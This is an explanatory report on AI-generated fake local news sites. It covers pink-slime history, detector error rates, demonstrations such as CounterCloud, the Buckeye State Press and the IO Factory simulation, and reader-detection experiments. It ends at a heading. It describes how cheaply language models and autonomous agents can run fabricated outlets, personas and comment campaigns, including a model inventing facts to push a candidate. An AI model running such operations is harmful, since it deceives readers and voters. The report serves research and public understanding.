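# AI-Generated Fake News Sites and Comments: How Convincing They Are and How They Are Detected

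## What a synthetic news site is and what "convincing" means

A synthetic news site presents itself as a news outlet, but a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes most of its articles. Some exist to collect advertising money. Others promote a candidate, a company or a government's position, usually without saying so. They range from a single page of reworded headlines to a full imitation of a local newspaper, with an editor, a staff and a mission statement.

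The South Florida Standard was one of the more complete imitations of a local news outlet. Its reporters were invented, as was its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, who was presented as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The site published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026) describes how journalists traced it to Drew Chapin, who runs an online reputation firm in Philadelphia. Chapin said he had set up 17 such sites as an experiment in search engine ranking.

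### The parts of an outlet

An operator can fake nearly everything a reader sees on a news site, not only the articles. At the South Florida Standard, an AI system had reworded stories from real outlets, many of them apparently from Florida Politics, a site that covers the state's government. The bylines belonged to personas, meaning invented people with names, biographies and fake headshots. The site also had other standard features of a newspaper, such as a masthead and a mission statement. Chapin showed a reporter that an AI assistant could produce a complete site in 15 minutes on a $10 domain.

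A byline can also name a real person who did not write the story. Deck (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, reports that the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn found at least three journalists whose author pages on centraljersey.com included stories they did not write. This is probably harder for a reader to catch than an invented reporter, since a search for the name turns up a real journalist's career.

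Signs that other people take a site seriously can also make it convincing. Reader comments are one such sign, and operators can fake them too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes an Iranian influence operation (a coordinated, covert effort to shift opinion) that planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Links from other websites are another sign, and search engines use them to rank pages. Some of Chapin's personas had personal websites that identified them as staff of his outlets. The site's administrators said openly that they wanted to build "search engine authority" and then sell the domain.

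Chapin said this part failed because search engines could tell a fake outlet from *The New York Times*. Chatbots may be less reliable at filtering out fake outlets. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers were picking up sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in key US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

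### Fake local papers before language models

Deceptive news outlets predate AI. In 2004 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, created a weekly newspaper in Illinois, the *Madison County Record*, to use against lawyers who sue companies. The paper did not mention the connection. *Pink Slime*, a study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, follows the paper's publisher, Brian Timpone, from the *Record* to Journatic, a company that sold cheap hyperlocal stories to newspapers. Freelancers in the Philippines wrote some of them under fake bylines. A whistleblower gave the product its lasting name, "pink slime", after the processed meat scraps that producers mix into hamburgers.

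People now use the term in two senses. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism reserves it for outlets that mimic local news while hiding a partisan or reputation-laundering purpose, which excludes clickbait sites run only for advertising income. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school and research body, uses it for both. In Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026), he applies it to Prism News, a start-up with more than 200 AI-generated local and hobby publications and no evident politics. The narrower sense is more useful for judging how convincing a site is, because a site with a hidden sponsor succeeds only if at least some readers believe it, while an advertising site needs only clicks.

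Priyanjana Bengani, a researcher at the Tow Center, made the first large count of pink slime sites for the Columbia Journalism Review. Her *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), published three years before ChatGPT was released, identifies at least 450, with names like *East Michigan News* and *Grand Canyon Times*. For two weeks, her team collected everything that 189 of these sites published. Of more than 15,000 different stories, only about a hundred, or less than one per cent, carried a human reporter's byline.

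Templates made this possible. As Bengani explains in CJR's *Investigating local partisan shadow news* (2020), a person writes two or three stories from a public dataset, their pattern becomes a template, and software fills in the gaps for every state or town in the data. Suitable datasets include petrol prices, census tables and campaign finance records. By August 2020 the network had passed 1,200 sites, and CJR's *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (2020) shows the same generated story, with different stock photographs, on more than 850 of them.

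Bengani guesses that the dull data stories are meant to lend credibility to the occasional partisan one, because readers trust stories with numbers in them. It is unclear whether this worked. The sites' Facebook pages drew negligible numbers of followers, likes and shares, but CJR observed that some sites from 2015 and 2016 had reached the first page of Google results, just below official government pages.

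### How a language model writes an article

Unlike a template, which turns tidy data into variations on one story, a language model can write on any subject without such data. It is a very large mathematical function that engineers have fitted to an enormous amount of text. Given any passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The county commission voted on Tuesday to", the token "approve" gets a high probability, "reject" a lower one and an unrelated verb almost none. The software picks a token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the article is complete. Further training makes the model follow requests, such as to reword a story or write a reporter's biography.

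If the request contains a genuine news report, the facts in that report become more probable in the output, and the model produces a paraphrase. Without a report, the model still generates a plausible county, vote and quotation from the chairman, because no step in drawing tokens checks whether a sentence is true. Operators can add a web search or an automatic check, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Prism runs automated quality checks before publication, yet one of its articles placed Traverse City, which is in northern Michigan, in the state's southwest. Repeatedly drawing likely tokens can also leave statistical patterns in the prose that detectors, the programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written, can look for.

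### Who wrote it, and whether it is true

It is tempting to treat "machine-written" and "fake" as the same thing. They come apart easily.

Prism published a story about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer in northern Michigan, without contacting him. Its software had summarised a report by UpNorthLive, a local news outlet. When Ezell read the result for Interlochen Public Radio, he called it "really just a summary of a story", but he was bothered by the AI-generated picture, which showed structures that his farm does not have.

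In 1782, Benjamin Franklin, then in France, used his own press to print a fake, entirely human-written supplement to Boston's *Independent Chronicle*. CJR's *"Pink Slime Journalism" and a history of media manipulation in America* (2024) reports that the date, numbering and layout were right, and that the supplement included advertisements and a notice about a missing horse. The main story, which claimed that Native American allies of the British were scalping women and children on a vast scale, was invented. Franklin sent copies to British editors, hoping they would spread it.

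A yes-or-no question ("real or fake?") is ambiguous. Someone who answers "fake" to the Ezell story might mean that a machine wrote it or that the farm does not exist. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) make this criticism of most earlier experiments in *Can Humans Tell?*, and they ask for two judgments instead. Their participants read a news fragment and record a source judgment on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and an authenticity judgment on a separate slider from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The same team's companion paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), describes the second slider as a measure of how believable the content appears, and readers can believe a false story or doubt a true one.

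Even two sliders don't separate a reader's judgment of the events from their judgment of the outlet. The South Florida Standard's stories on the state budget and on deaths in state mental hospitals derived from actual reporting, so a reader who rated them legitimate would have been roughly right about the events but quite wrong about the outlet.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, based its definition of an "AI content farm" on this second kind of deception. A site qualifies if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote it. The content does not have to be false, but NewsGuard says that such sites often originate false claims. It had found 3,006 of them by March 2026. Prism is hard to classify under this definition because it publishes a page disclosing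 its use of AI but runs its stories under the bylines of nearly 40 reporters who do not exist.

### Three tests of "convincing"

Calling a synthetic article or site "convincing" can mean that readers cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote it, that readers trust it, or that software cannot flag it. Researchers test these separately, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

To test whether readers can tell machine-written texts from human-written ones, an experimenter shows them both kinds and asks whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The machine-written texts pass if readers do no better than chance.

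Trust reflects readers' judgments about whether news is authentic, and measuring it requires a comparison with genuine news. Loth and colleagues found that their participants fell into two groups, "Skeptics", who gave low trust to everything, and "Believers", who gave high trust to everything. A Skeptic's rejection of a fabricated story doesn't show skill at spotting fakes, because the same person would also reject a true story from a real newspaper. Trust can also change with labeling. According to *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a review of research on AI-generated material, disclosing that an AI wrote an article can lower its credibility even when the article is accurate.

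The software test, which concerns detectors, is the easiest to read too much into, because its results don't show whether a story is true. A perfect detector would correctly pass Franklin's atrocity story as human-written and correctly flag Prism's piece about the chicken farm as machine-written.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Detectors sometimes miss machine-written texts and sometimes flag texts that people wrote. Four terms describe how often these errors happen and what they mean for the person who has to act on a flag. In a made-up example, an editor runs 1,000 articles through a detector, and 100 of them are machine-written.

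| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all articles that are machine-written, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written articles that the detector flags, here 90 in 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of human-written articles that it flags, here 45 in 900, or 5 per cent.

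The editor, though, has a pile of 135 flagged articles and wants to know how many of them deserve it. That is the precision, 90 in 135, or about 67 per cent. A third of the pile is the work of innocent humans. People often read a 5 per cent false positive rate as a 5 per cent chance that any given flag is mistaken, and in this example the real chance is more than six times that. The general formula is:

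precision = (true positive rate × base rate) ÷ (true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate affects the number of both true and false positives, so the same detector becomes less precise as machine-written articles become rarer. This is one reason to have a person check the software's results. NewsGuard uses a detector from Pangram Labs to find candidate sites, and its analysts then review the results and remove the false positives.

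The same arithmetic applies to human readers. About 98 per cent of the fragments in Loth and colleagues' experiment were machine-written, so a participant who could not tell machine-written from human-written text could have been right about 98 per cent of the time by calling every fragment machine-written. That participant's true positive and false positive rates would both have been 100 per cent.

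## Demonstrations: generating a whole outlet, from article to comment

Since 2019, artists, programmers, journalists and academics have built synthetic news sites to see how hard it is. Most of their accounts give the cost, the time taken or the amount of output, which the operators of real sites rarely disclose. The accounts also show which parts of an outlet could be automated in a given year, starting with articles that made almost no sense.

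### Two early sites

The earliest of these demonstrations, newsby.ml, was an art project from Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Myths of Our Time*, Růžička, Kang and colleagues (2019) describe collecting 245,973 news articles, about 197 million words, and choosing three topics: North Korea, American politics, and fake news itself. They trained a small language model for each topic. The models were LSTMs, an older design than the one behind ChatGPT and much worse at keeping track of what came earlier in a text.

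Much of the output repeated itself or copied the training articles outright. To remove the copies, the team compared each generated sentence with every sentence in the original articles and kept it only if it differed from its closest match by more than 30 per cent. People did most of the remaining work. They chose the titles and photographs, trimmed and reordered sentences in the summaries, and cut the most broken sentences from the articles. They also invented a correspondent, Misun Lean, whose name is a pun on "ML" (machine learning) and whose portrait came from an image generator. One of the finished articles is titled "GPS-guidance system hovering over the Sea of Japan".

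Růžička and colleagues conceded that many of the sentences would not fool a human judge. But when they ran the articles through FakerFact, a program that classifies the apparent intention of online texts, it did not flag them. It rated the GPS article as only slightly opinionated. The team took this as a sign that fake news is hard to detect. It seems safer to conclude only that FakerFact did not catch these articles, because it checked for slant and sensationalism, and nonsense can lack both.

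NotRealNews.net, from the same year, had better prose and apparently a real audience. In *NotRealNews.net*, Dantuluri recalls training the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on hundreds of thousands of news articles. Four Raspberry Pis, hobbyist computers about the size of a bank card, published the results. The text was barely coherent enough to pass as human, but over seven months the network of blogs collected 12 million impressions (appearances on a screen) across Facebook, Reddit and the forum Hacker News.

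Dantuluri interviewed users and concluded that many had shared articles based on the headline and picture, to support something they already believed. Facebook groups shared stories about local politics more widely than other stories, and very few people, if any, read to the end. Dantuluri later removed the pages from search engines because of safety concerns.

The impression count is Dantuluri's own, and an impression doesn't mean that someone read the article. If the count is even roughly right, though, no other demonstration has reached nearly as large an audience, and few had worse articles. That would suggest that prose quality matters less for spreading a story on social media than one might expect.

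### Fifty articles in eight hours

By 2023, models could write fluent articles, and one person could use them to make a whole news site in a day. That June, Sensus, a Swedish association for popular education, published a site called Nyhetsveckan ("The News Week"). Haag (2023) reports for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts that one person made it in eight hours with two AI systems, including about 50 articles with their pictures and authors. Sensus wanted the site mainly for a panel discussion at Almedalen, an annual political forum.

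The site's "about" page described an invented history, with the newspaper in print since 1987 and online since 2008, gave unverifiable readership figures, and promised "The truth, unfiltered". Some of the invented articles were fairly harmless, but others repeated false stories that fact-checkers see every day, such as a warning about nanotechnology in vaccines. A red label at the top of each page identified the site as fictitious and AI-created.

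Nyhetsveckan seems to have been a fixed collection of articles. A site that responds to each day's news without a human operator is harder to build.

### CounterCloud, stage by stage

In the spring of 2023, an anonymous engineer who goes by Neapaw built CounterCloud to automate an entire influence operation, and explained it in a video. PGI, a security firm that investigates such operations, describes CounterCloud's politics as pro-US, anti-Russia, pro-Biden and anti-Trump. The engineer could have picked any side, and chose this one partly because Russian state media published so much that there was something new to answer every few minutes.

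The software first looked for stories by monitoring a fixed list of outlets, including RT and Sputnik, which the Russian state runs, and the American site the Daily Beast. The engineer had also given it positions to promote and others to oppose. When a new article appeared, a gatekeeper module filtered it out if it wasn't worth a response, as with a report of a football score, which leaves nothing to dispute.

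If the article passed, a language model used its text to write a counter-article. Some counter-articles questioned the original's accuracy, and others used invented stories or historical events against it. They varied in tone, style and structure. The engineer found that this worked remarkably well, and thought it was because disagreeing is easier than coming up with a new argument. That fits how language models behave, since the original article supplies the people, places and events, and the model only has to use them to argue the opposite.

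The software then attributed the piece to an invented journalist whose name, biography and photograph suited the article's language and likely location. It reused the original article's picture where possible and otherwise generated one. Some articles also had an audio clip of a synthetic newsreader reading a summary.

CounterCloud also added comments to some articles and left others without any, because real sites don't have a discussion under every article. When the engineer tried working conspiracy theories into the articles, they seemed out of place, so they went into the comments, which could be cruder without making the articles less convincing as journalism. Generated hate speech also appeared only in the comments, in one of seven comment types. PGI thinks the model struggled to fit such material smoothly into news-style writing. The engineer says the model did this perfectly well,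 but the result no longer looked like a newspaper.

The last stage applied the same method to Twitter (now X). The software followed chosen accounts, the gatekeeper selected which tweets to answer, and the model wrote the replies. If a tweet already matched CounterCloud's politics, the software marked it for a like or a retweet. None of this reached Twitter. The replies appeared only on the project's own password-protected site.

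After a month's work by one developer, CounterCloud ran for three days with no human involvement. Rebuilding it around an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run privately, took another two weeks, and this version worked almost as well in a two-day test. In total, the project took two people two months, cost less than $400 a month to run, and produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day. Banias (2023) said in *Hacking Reality*, a conference talk about the project, that CounterCloud was important because it ran without people, when almost all AI-based disinformation campaigns still needed human support.

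The developers also said that the output was convincing 90 per cent of the time. No readers were involved, and the figure appears to be the developers' own impression of their articles. PGI objected that the developers never specified what "convincing" meant or how they had arrived at the percentage.

### Buying a site

In *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (The Wall Street Journal, 2024), NewsGuard journalist Jack Brewster describes buying a synthetic news site in the spring of 2024. He paid a freelancer $80, plus $25 for the web address and hosting, and had a working site about two days later. He named it the Buckeye State Press to resemble the *Columbus Dispatch*, a long-established Ohio newspaper. The site ran on ChatGPT, and nearly everything on it was an uncredited rewrite of a story from a real news outlet.

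Brewster had asked for a site that favoured Bernie Moreno, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, over the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown. The freelancer ignored this request at first, so Brewster added the instruction himself, and within minutes the site was producing pro-Moreno articles.

Many of the articles were ridiculous. An announcement of basketball awards became a story about Moreno's strong support for high school basketball, and the obituary of a Youngstown woman compared her values with his. Others were wrong in ways a reader could easily miss. One article presented Moreno as an advocate of better licensing for cannabis businesses, although he had not supported the measure that legalised the drug and the original story in the *Dayton Daily News* never mentioned him. Two days later Brewster switched the site's allegiance to Brown by slightly changing the instruction.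 The site then reported that Brown had made a surprise appearance at a fig festival, but there is no record of the visit.

These inventions are unsurprising, since the source stories didn't mention the candidate and the model had to make up a connection to follow the instruction. Brewster thought a few adjustments would make the articles far more convincing. That's plausible, but he didn't try it.

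In *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI* (2024), Emanuel Maiberg of the technology news site 404 Media describes buying a similar but non-political site that June to see whether AI could do his job. His site, Prototype.Press, also took a freelancer two days to build and used ChatGPT. It published 53 articles on 17 June, while the four journalists at 404 Media publish between two and six a day.

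Prototype.Press rewrote stories from *Wired*, *Forbes*, CNET, The Verge and 404 Media itself. Maiberg could find no factual errors in the results, in sharp contrast to the Buckeye State Press, probably because the model had the simpler task of summarising. He did find smaller faults. Some articles referred to things that "the author" had noticed, without revealing that the author was Maiberg. Many ended with a platitude that was not in the original, such as a call for developers and users to work together on ethical challenges.

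Maiberg came to think that AI had improved an old trade more than it had created a new one. The freelancer had assembled the site from standard components, one of them on sale since 2011. Before language models, people running such sites used "spinners", programs that replace words with synonyms so that a copied article looks new. The freelancer also sold AI as an extra, raising his advertised price of $100 to $250 because the basic package did not include it.

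Maiberg took Prototype.Press out of public view after he and his colleagues noticed that it had copied an in-depth investigation by *Wired*. 404 Media reports that the site had almost no traffic.

### Newsrooms of agents

Brewster and Maiberg both used a fixed chain of software in which the model rewrote whatever text it received. By 2026 people were building sites with AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can carry out a series of steps, such as searching for a story, drafting it and checking the draft, without a person prompting each one.

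Hackaday's *LLM-Generated Newspaper Provides Ultimate In Niche Publications* describes two newspapers that Rafael Ben-Ari set up in this way in early 2026. One covers the AI industry, and the other covers old computers and imitates the newspaper in the video game *SimCity 2000*. Some agents work as reporters and others as editors. Ben-Ari can assign each a different model, so that a small, cheap one handles the easy jobs. A Hackaday reader objected that the job titles were a pretence, because the same language model does everything. Another replied that dividing the work has a practical effect, because each agent starts without text from earlier tasks that could influence its output. Ben-Ari has shared the code and doesn't appear to be trying to fool anybody.

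A site launched in June 2026 gives a better idea of the cost. According to *Two AI agents run my news site*, the founder gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 an empty folder and a product description on the evening the model was released, and a publication was live less than 24 hours later. Five things broke on the first day, and the fix for each became a permanent safeguard. The site uses a powerful model as supervisor and a cheaper one for routine work, and costs tens of pounds a month to run. That is more than Brewster paid, probably because agents make many more requests to a model for each article.

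These outlets still rely on human reporters. The Dissent, a local news site run by AI agents, has had pilots in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Its creator hopes that residents will send in information for AI reporters and editors to verify. For now, the agents combine human journalists' stories with city press releases, public records and comments on sports blogs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

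### An influence operation with simulated readers

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is more automated than any of these. It simulated a social media platform with 10,000 artificial users, then added 1,000 AI operators, which posted and commented under the direction of an AI manager. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B generated all of their behaviour. IO Factory isn't a news site, though, and no human saw what it produced.

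The researchers decided what each campaign should change and in which direction, and the software then ran the campaign in ten phases. Its operators studied the population and devised messages, then established their accounts, published material, shared it and joined other users' conversations. Its manager reviewed the results and could revise its guidance for another round. One campaign was meant to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired each run with one that had the same users but no operators.

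The simulated users' attitudes were scored from 0 to 10. Compared with the matching runs, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

To interpret these numbers, it helps to know how a simulated user changes its mind. When the platform showed a user a post, a language model acting as a judge could rate the post, and a fixed formula turned the rating into a shift in attitude:

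shift = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Suppose persuasiveness and trust are both 0.5, the judge's confidence is 0.8, the update rate is 0.1 and everything else is 1. The user then moves by 0.02 points. Seeing the same post again moves the user less, and a user with no trust in the source doesn't move at all.

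The formula therefore guarantees that attitudes shift whenever the judge rates the operators' posts as relevant and persuasive and users have some trust in the accounts. Real people may ignore the same posts or resent them, and Olejnik and colleagues write that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The stronger finding is that a freely available model kept 1,000 accounts working through an entire campaign without a person choosing the individual actions, and that about half of the simulated users interacted with those accounts at least once.

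*We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, in Olejnik's newsletter TechLetters, makes the bigger claim that the experiment proves AI systems can now run a whole information campaign. Whether it was the first is debatable. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), from five months earlier, describes 10 AI operators that promoted a fictitious candidate to 40 simulated users on an imitation of X. The researchers later got consistent results with 500 agents. IO Factory is larger and covers more of a campaign, from the initial study of the population to the final assessment, so whether it was first depends on how much of a campaign a system must run by itself to count.

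### What a synthetic outlet costs

| Demonstration | Model | Cost | Time to build | Output | Human work | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newsby.ml (2019) | Three small LSTMs | Not reported | Not reported | A blog on three topics | Choosing titles and photographs, editing, assembling articles | Public, size not reported |
| NotRealNews.net (2019) | Smallest GPT-2 | Not reported | Not reported | A network of blogs over seven months | Training and set-up | 12 million impressions, by the maker's count |
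| Nyhetsveckan (2023) | Two AI systems | Not reported | 8 hours | About 50 articles | One person's work for those 8 hours | Public from June to July |
| CounterCloud (2023) | ChatGPT, then an open-weight model | Under $400 a month | 2 months | About 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, with comments | None during test runs | None |
| Buckeye State Press (2024) | ChatGPT | $105, then about $8 a month | 2 days | Dozens of articles a day | A freelancer's set-up, Brewster's instructions | None |
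| Prototype.Press (2024) | ChatGPT | $365.63 | 2 days | 53 articles in one day | A freelancer's set-up, Maiberg's choice of topics | Close to zero |
| Ben-Ari's newspapers (2026) | Can differ by agent | Not reported | Not reported | Two niche newspapers | Set-up | Not reported |
| *Two AI agents run my news site* (2026) | Claude Fable 5 and a cheaper model | Tens of pounds a month | Under 24 hours | One live news site | Product description | Not reported |
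| IO Factory (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | Not reported | Not reported | Posts and comments from 1,000 accounts | Choice of goals and limits | 10,000 simulated users |

CounterCloud cost $400 a month, or roughly 67 cents per article, though that money also paid for tweets, pictures and audio. A year later, Brewster estimated that model fees for 50 to 100 articles a day would be $3 a month or less, which is at most a fifth of a cent per article. The comparison is loose, but CounterCloud's cost per article was more than 100 times Brewster's estimate.

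By 2024, the main expense was hiring a freelancer, at about three quarters of Brewster's bill and two thirds of Maiberg's. This expense may now be avoidable, since Drew Chapin needed only an AI assistant, 15 minutes and a $10 domain. None of these figures includes the cost of reporting, which the *Dayton Daily News*, *Wired* and the other copied outlets had already paid.

### What most of the makers did not measure

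The demonstrations leave little doubt that one person can run a synthetic outlet very cheaply. Brewster's freelancer said he had already made more than 500 AI news sites, so this was already known by then. People are more likely to publicise a build that worked than one that didn't, so these accounts are a better guide to what is possible than to what usually happens.

These demonstrations are much weaker evidence about whether readers believe the articles. None of the makers showed a sample of readers the generated articles alongside genuine news and asked them to judge each article's source or authenticity. Dantuluri came closest by interviewing users, but people who shared a story are a poor guide to those who scrolled past it.

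The demonstrations also provide little evidence about audiences. CounterCloud and the Buckeye State Press had no visitors because their makers kept them private, and Prototype.Press was public for only a short time. Its lack of traffic shows that publishing 53 articles a day doesn't attract readers by itself, but leaves open what a patient operator with an advertising budget could achieve.

Most of the makers did not test their articles against a detector either. The team behind newsby.ml ran its articles through FakerFact, but that software checks for slant, not machine writing. It is therefore unknown whether a detector would have caught CounterCloud's counter-articles, or whether their varied styles would have made any difference.

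### Objections to building them at all

Nyhetsveckan drew criticism almost immediately. Brit Stakson, an author and media strategist, called it "unethical and irresponsible" to spread more lies to teach people about lies, and thought that an educational association had better tools. Haag objected that visitors could close the red warning label, and that anybody could crop it out of a screenshot and pass the article on as real.

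Siavash Vatanijalal, the digital strategist who made the site, replied that a hands-on example teaches people more than a theoretical one. He accepted that the harmful articles could have been different. He also said that a visitor could have removed the labels anyway, which is true but supports Haag's case more than his own. Sensus locked the site in July 2023. Haag thought it should have been open only to researchers from the start.

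CounterCloud's maker had taken roughly that precaution. The engineer admitted being tempted to release the system to see whether it worked on real people, but decided that this would cross a line because it would mean actively spreading disinformation that nobody could take back. In *a developer built a propaganda machine using openai tech*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, an anonymous commenter suggested that being fooled and finding out months later would teach a person something that a video can't. Another replied that some people would resent being tricked and that the false stories might circulate for years.

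The engineer proposed opening the site to the public, clearly marked as disinformation, and letting visitors enter their own narratives so that the technology would seem less mysterious. The blog post *In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation & CounterCloud* goes further and argues for making such tools open-source so that more people could examine them and work on the problems they create. However, this would also give a working system to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Banias presented CounterCloud at a conference in October 2023 without releasing a tool.

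Keeping a site private protects the public, but nobody learns how the public would have reacted. To study reactions, researchers can recruit readers who agree to take part and learn the truth afterwards.

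## Can readers tell machine-written articles from human ones?

Most people do little better than guessing at whether a person or a machine wrote a news article. A small group does much better, and most of those researchers have found so far work with language models regularly. Both findings come from experiments that showed people articles without the surrounding website.

### Tests of the first news-writing models

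In 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with GPT-2, the model behind NotRealNews.net. The first, described in the paper's appendix, began in July 2019 and compared a *New York Times* story about North Korea with versions from three sizes of the model. In its first stage, 125 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read each version. Kreps and colleagues concluded that people were "largely incapable" of telling machine-written text from human-written text, although reading the machine-written text did little to change their views on policy.

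That first experiment measured how credible the stories seemed, which is closer to judging whether a story is authentic than judging whether a person or a machine wrote it. The difference matters because readers noticed grammatical and factual errors in the generated stories but still found them believable, according to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*.

In the 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, OpenAI reported that readers identified its news articles barely more often than chance. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to identify stories, news articles and recipes written by GPT-2 and GPT-3. The workers were correct 50 to 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, according to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text to only about 55 per cent, according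 to the review of earlier research in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

### Six models and 2,318 judgments

*Can Humans Tell?*, by Loth and colleagues, is one of the larger recent tests on news. It collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, who rated the source and authenticity of news fragments on separate sliders. The machine-written fragments came from three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and three smaller models that anyone can download (Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). The human-written fragments came from established outlets and databases of known misinformation.

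Loth and colleagues conclude that "humans cannot reliably tell" machine-written text from human-written text. On average, readers gave both kinds about the same source rating. If readers rated both kinds alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 38 per cent of the time (p = 0.38). Average ratings for all six models were between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the small models did about as well as GPT-4o.

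They may well be right about most people, but this experiment is weak evidence for their claim because about 98 per cent of the fragments were machine-written.

### How much can 46 judgments show?

If the judgments split in the same proportion as the fragments, about 2,272 were of machine-written texts and only 46 were of human-written ones. The average for the human texts is therefore very imprecise, and extra judgments of machine-written texts do almost nothing to make it more precise.

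The usual measure of the size of a difference is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). It follows approximately from the t statistic and the sizes of the two groups:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Loth and colleagues report t = 0.87 and d = 0.04, but this effect size doesn't fit their groups of 2,272 and 46 judgments. For two independent groups, d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The square root is about 0.149 here, so d should be about 0.13, roughly three times the reported figure. The formula gives 0.04 only if the groups are equal, with 1,159 judgments in each.

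The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.149, or from −0.16 to 0.42. If a positive value means readers tended towards the correct answer, and if ratings follow a bell curve, readers would get about 53 per cent right (range 47 to 58) in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats all judgments as independent, although some came from the same person.

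The finding of "no significant difference" is evidence that the average participant was not good at this task. An average accuracy of 70 per cent, for example, would be very hard to reconcile with the data. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability, so the finding does not show that participants had none. With an even split, the same number of judgments would have given an interval of about 0.08 either side of the estimate.

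Loth and colleagues also report fewer judgments in total than their other figures imply. They write that every participant judged at least five fragments, which for 1,054 people would make at least 5,270 judgments. Their comparison of the six models implies 2,355 judgments of machine-written texts alone, which is also more than the total they report for human and machine-written texts combined.

*Interrupting the Chain*, a later paper by the same team (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reports 2,438 judgments from 504 participants. Its counts for individual models also add up to 2,355, so at most 83 judgments were of human texts. Even 83 would narrow the interval only to about 0.22 either side.

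An average near the middle of the slider also does not mean 50 per cent accuracy. The appendix to *Eroding the Truth-Default* lists 0.5 as the value for "no choice", so participants who left the slider alone pulled the average towards the middle. In the later paper, any score of 0.5 or more counted as "machine", so somebody who never touched the slider would have been right about almost every text.

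That paper reports that participants recognised 58.4 per cent of machine-written texts. It doesn't report how often they mistook human-written texts for machine-written ones, so the figure could reflect either skill or a general tendency to suspect that texts were machine-written.

In the later paper, participants recognised 58.6 per cent of the false machine-written fragments but only 44.6 per cent of the true ones, a comparison that doesn't depend on the human texts. Perhaps they took an implausible story as a sign that a machine had written it. If so, sites like the South Florida Standard, which mostly reworded real reports, have an advantage over sites that invent their news. Loth and colleagues suggest that an operator could use accurate articles to build credibility before publishing false ones.

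### Altered news from South Africa

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) paired ten true articles from South African outlets with false versions produced by GPT-4o. 89 people, 56 of them South African, rated all 20 articles only for authenticity, from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"). The fakes averaged 3.37 and the true articles 3.27.

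The fakes were rated a tenth of a point more believable than the real articles, but that gap rests on ten articles of each kind, and Schlippe and colleagues report no significance test for it. It is safer to conclude only that these readers showed no sign of being able to tell the fakes from the real articles.

The fakes were hard to catch mainly because readers could not tell from the wording which details were invented. In one true article, a provincial police commissioner accused senior officers of working with a crime syndicate. The false version kept most of the story but added invented, unnamed insiders who attributed the accusations to a grudge over a missed appointment. A human writer intent on deceiving readers could have made the same change.

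Schlippe and colleagues found that South Africans were better than the other participants at recognising true news about their country and worse at recognising fakes. Higher trust would produce both results. South Africans gave the true articles an average of about 3.41 and the fakes about 3.49, while the others gave them about 2.92 and 3.19. Neither group rated the true articles higher than the fakes, and the South Africans were more trusting of both, much like the "Believers" in Loth and colleagues' experiment.

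### People who write with chatbots

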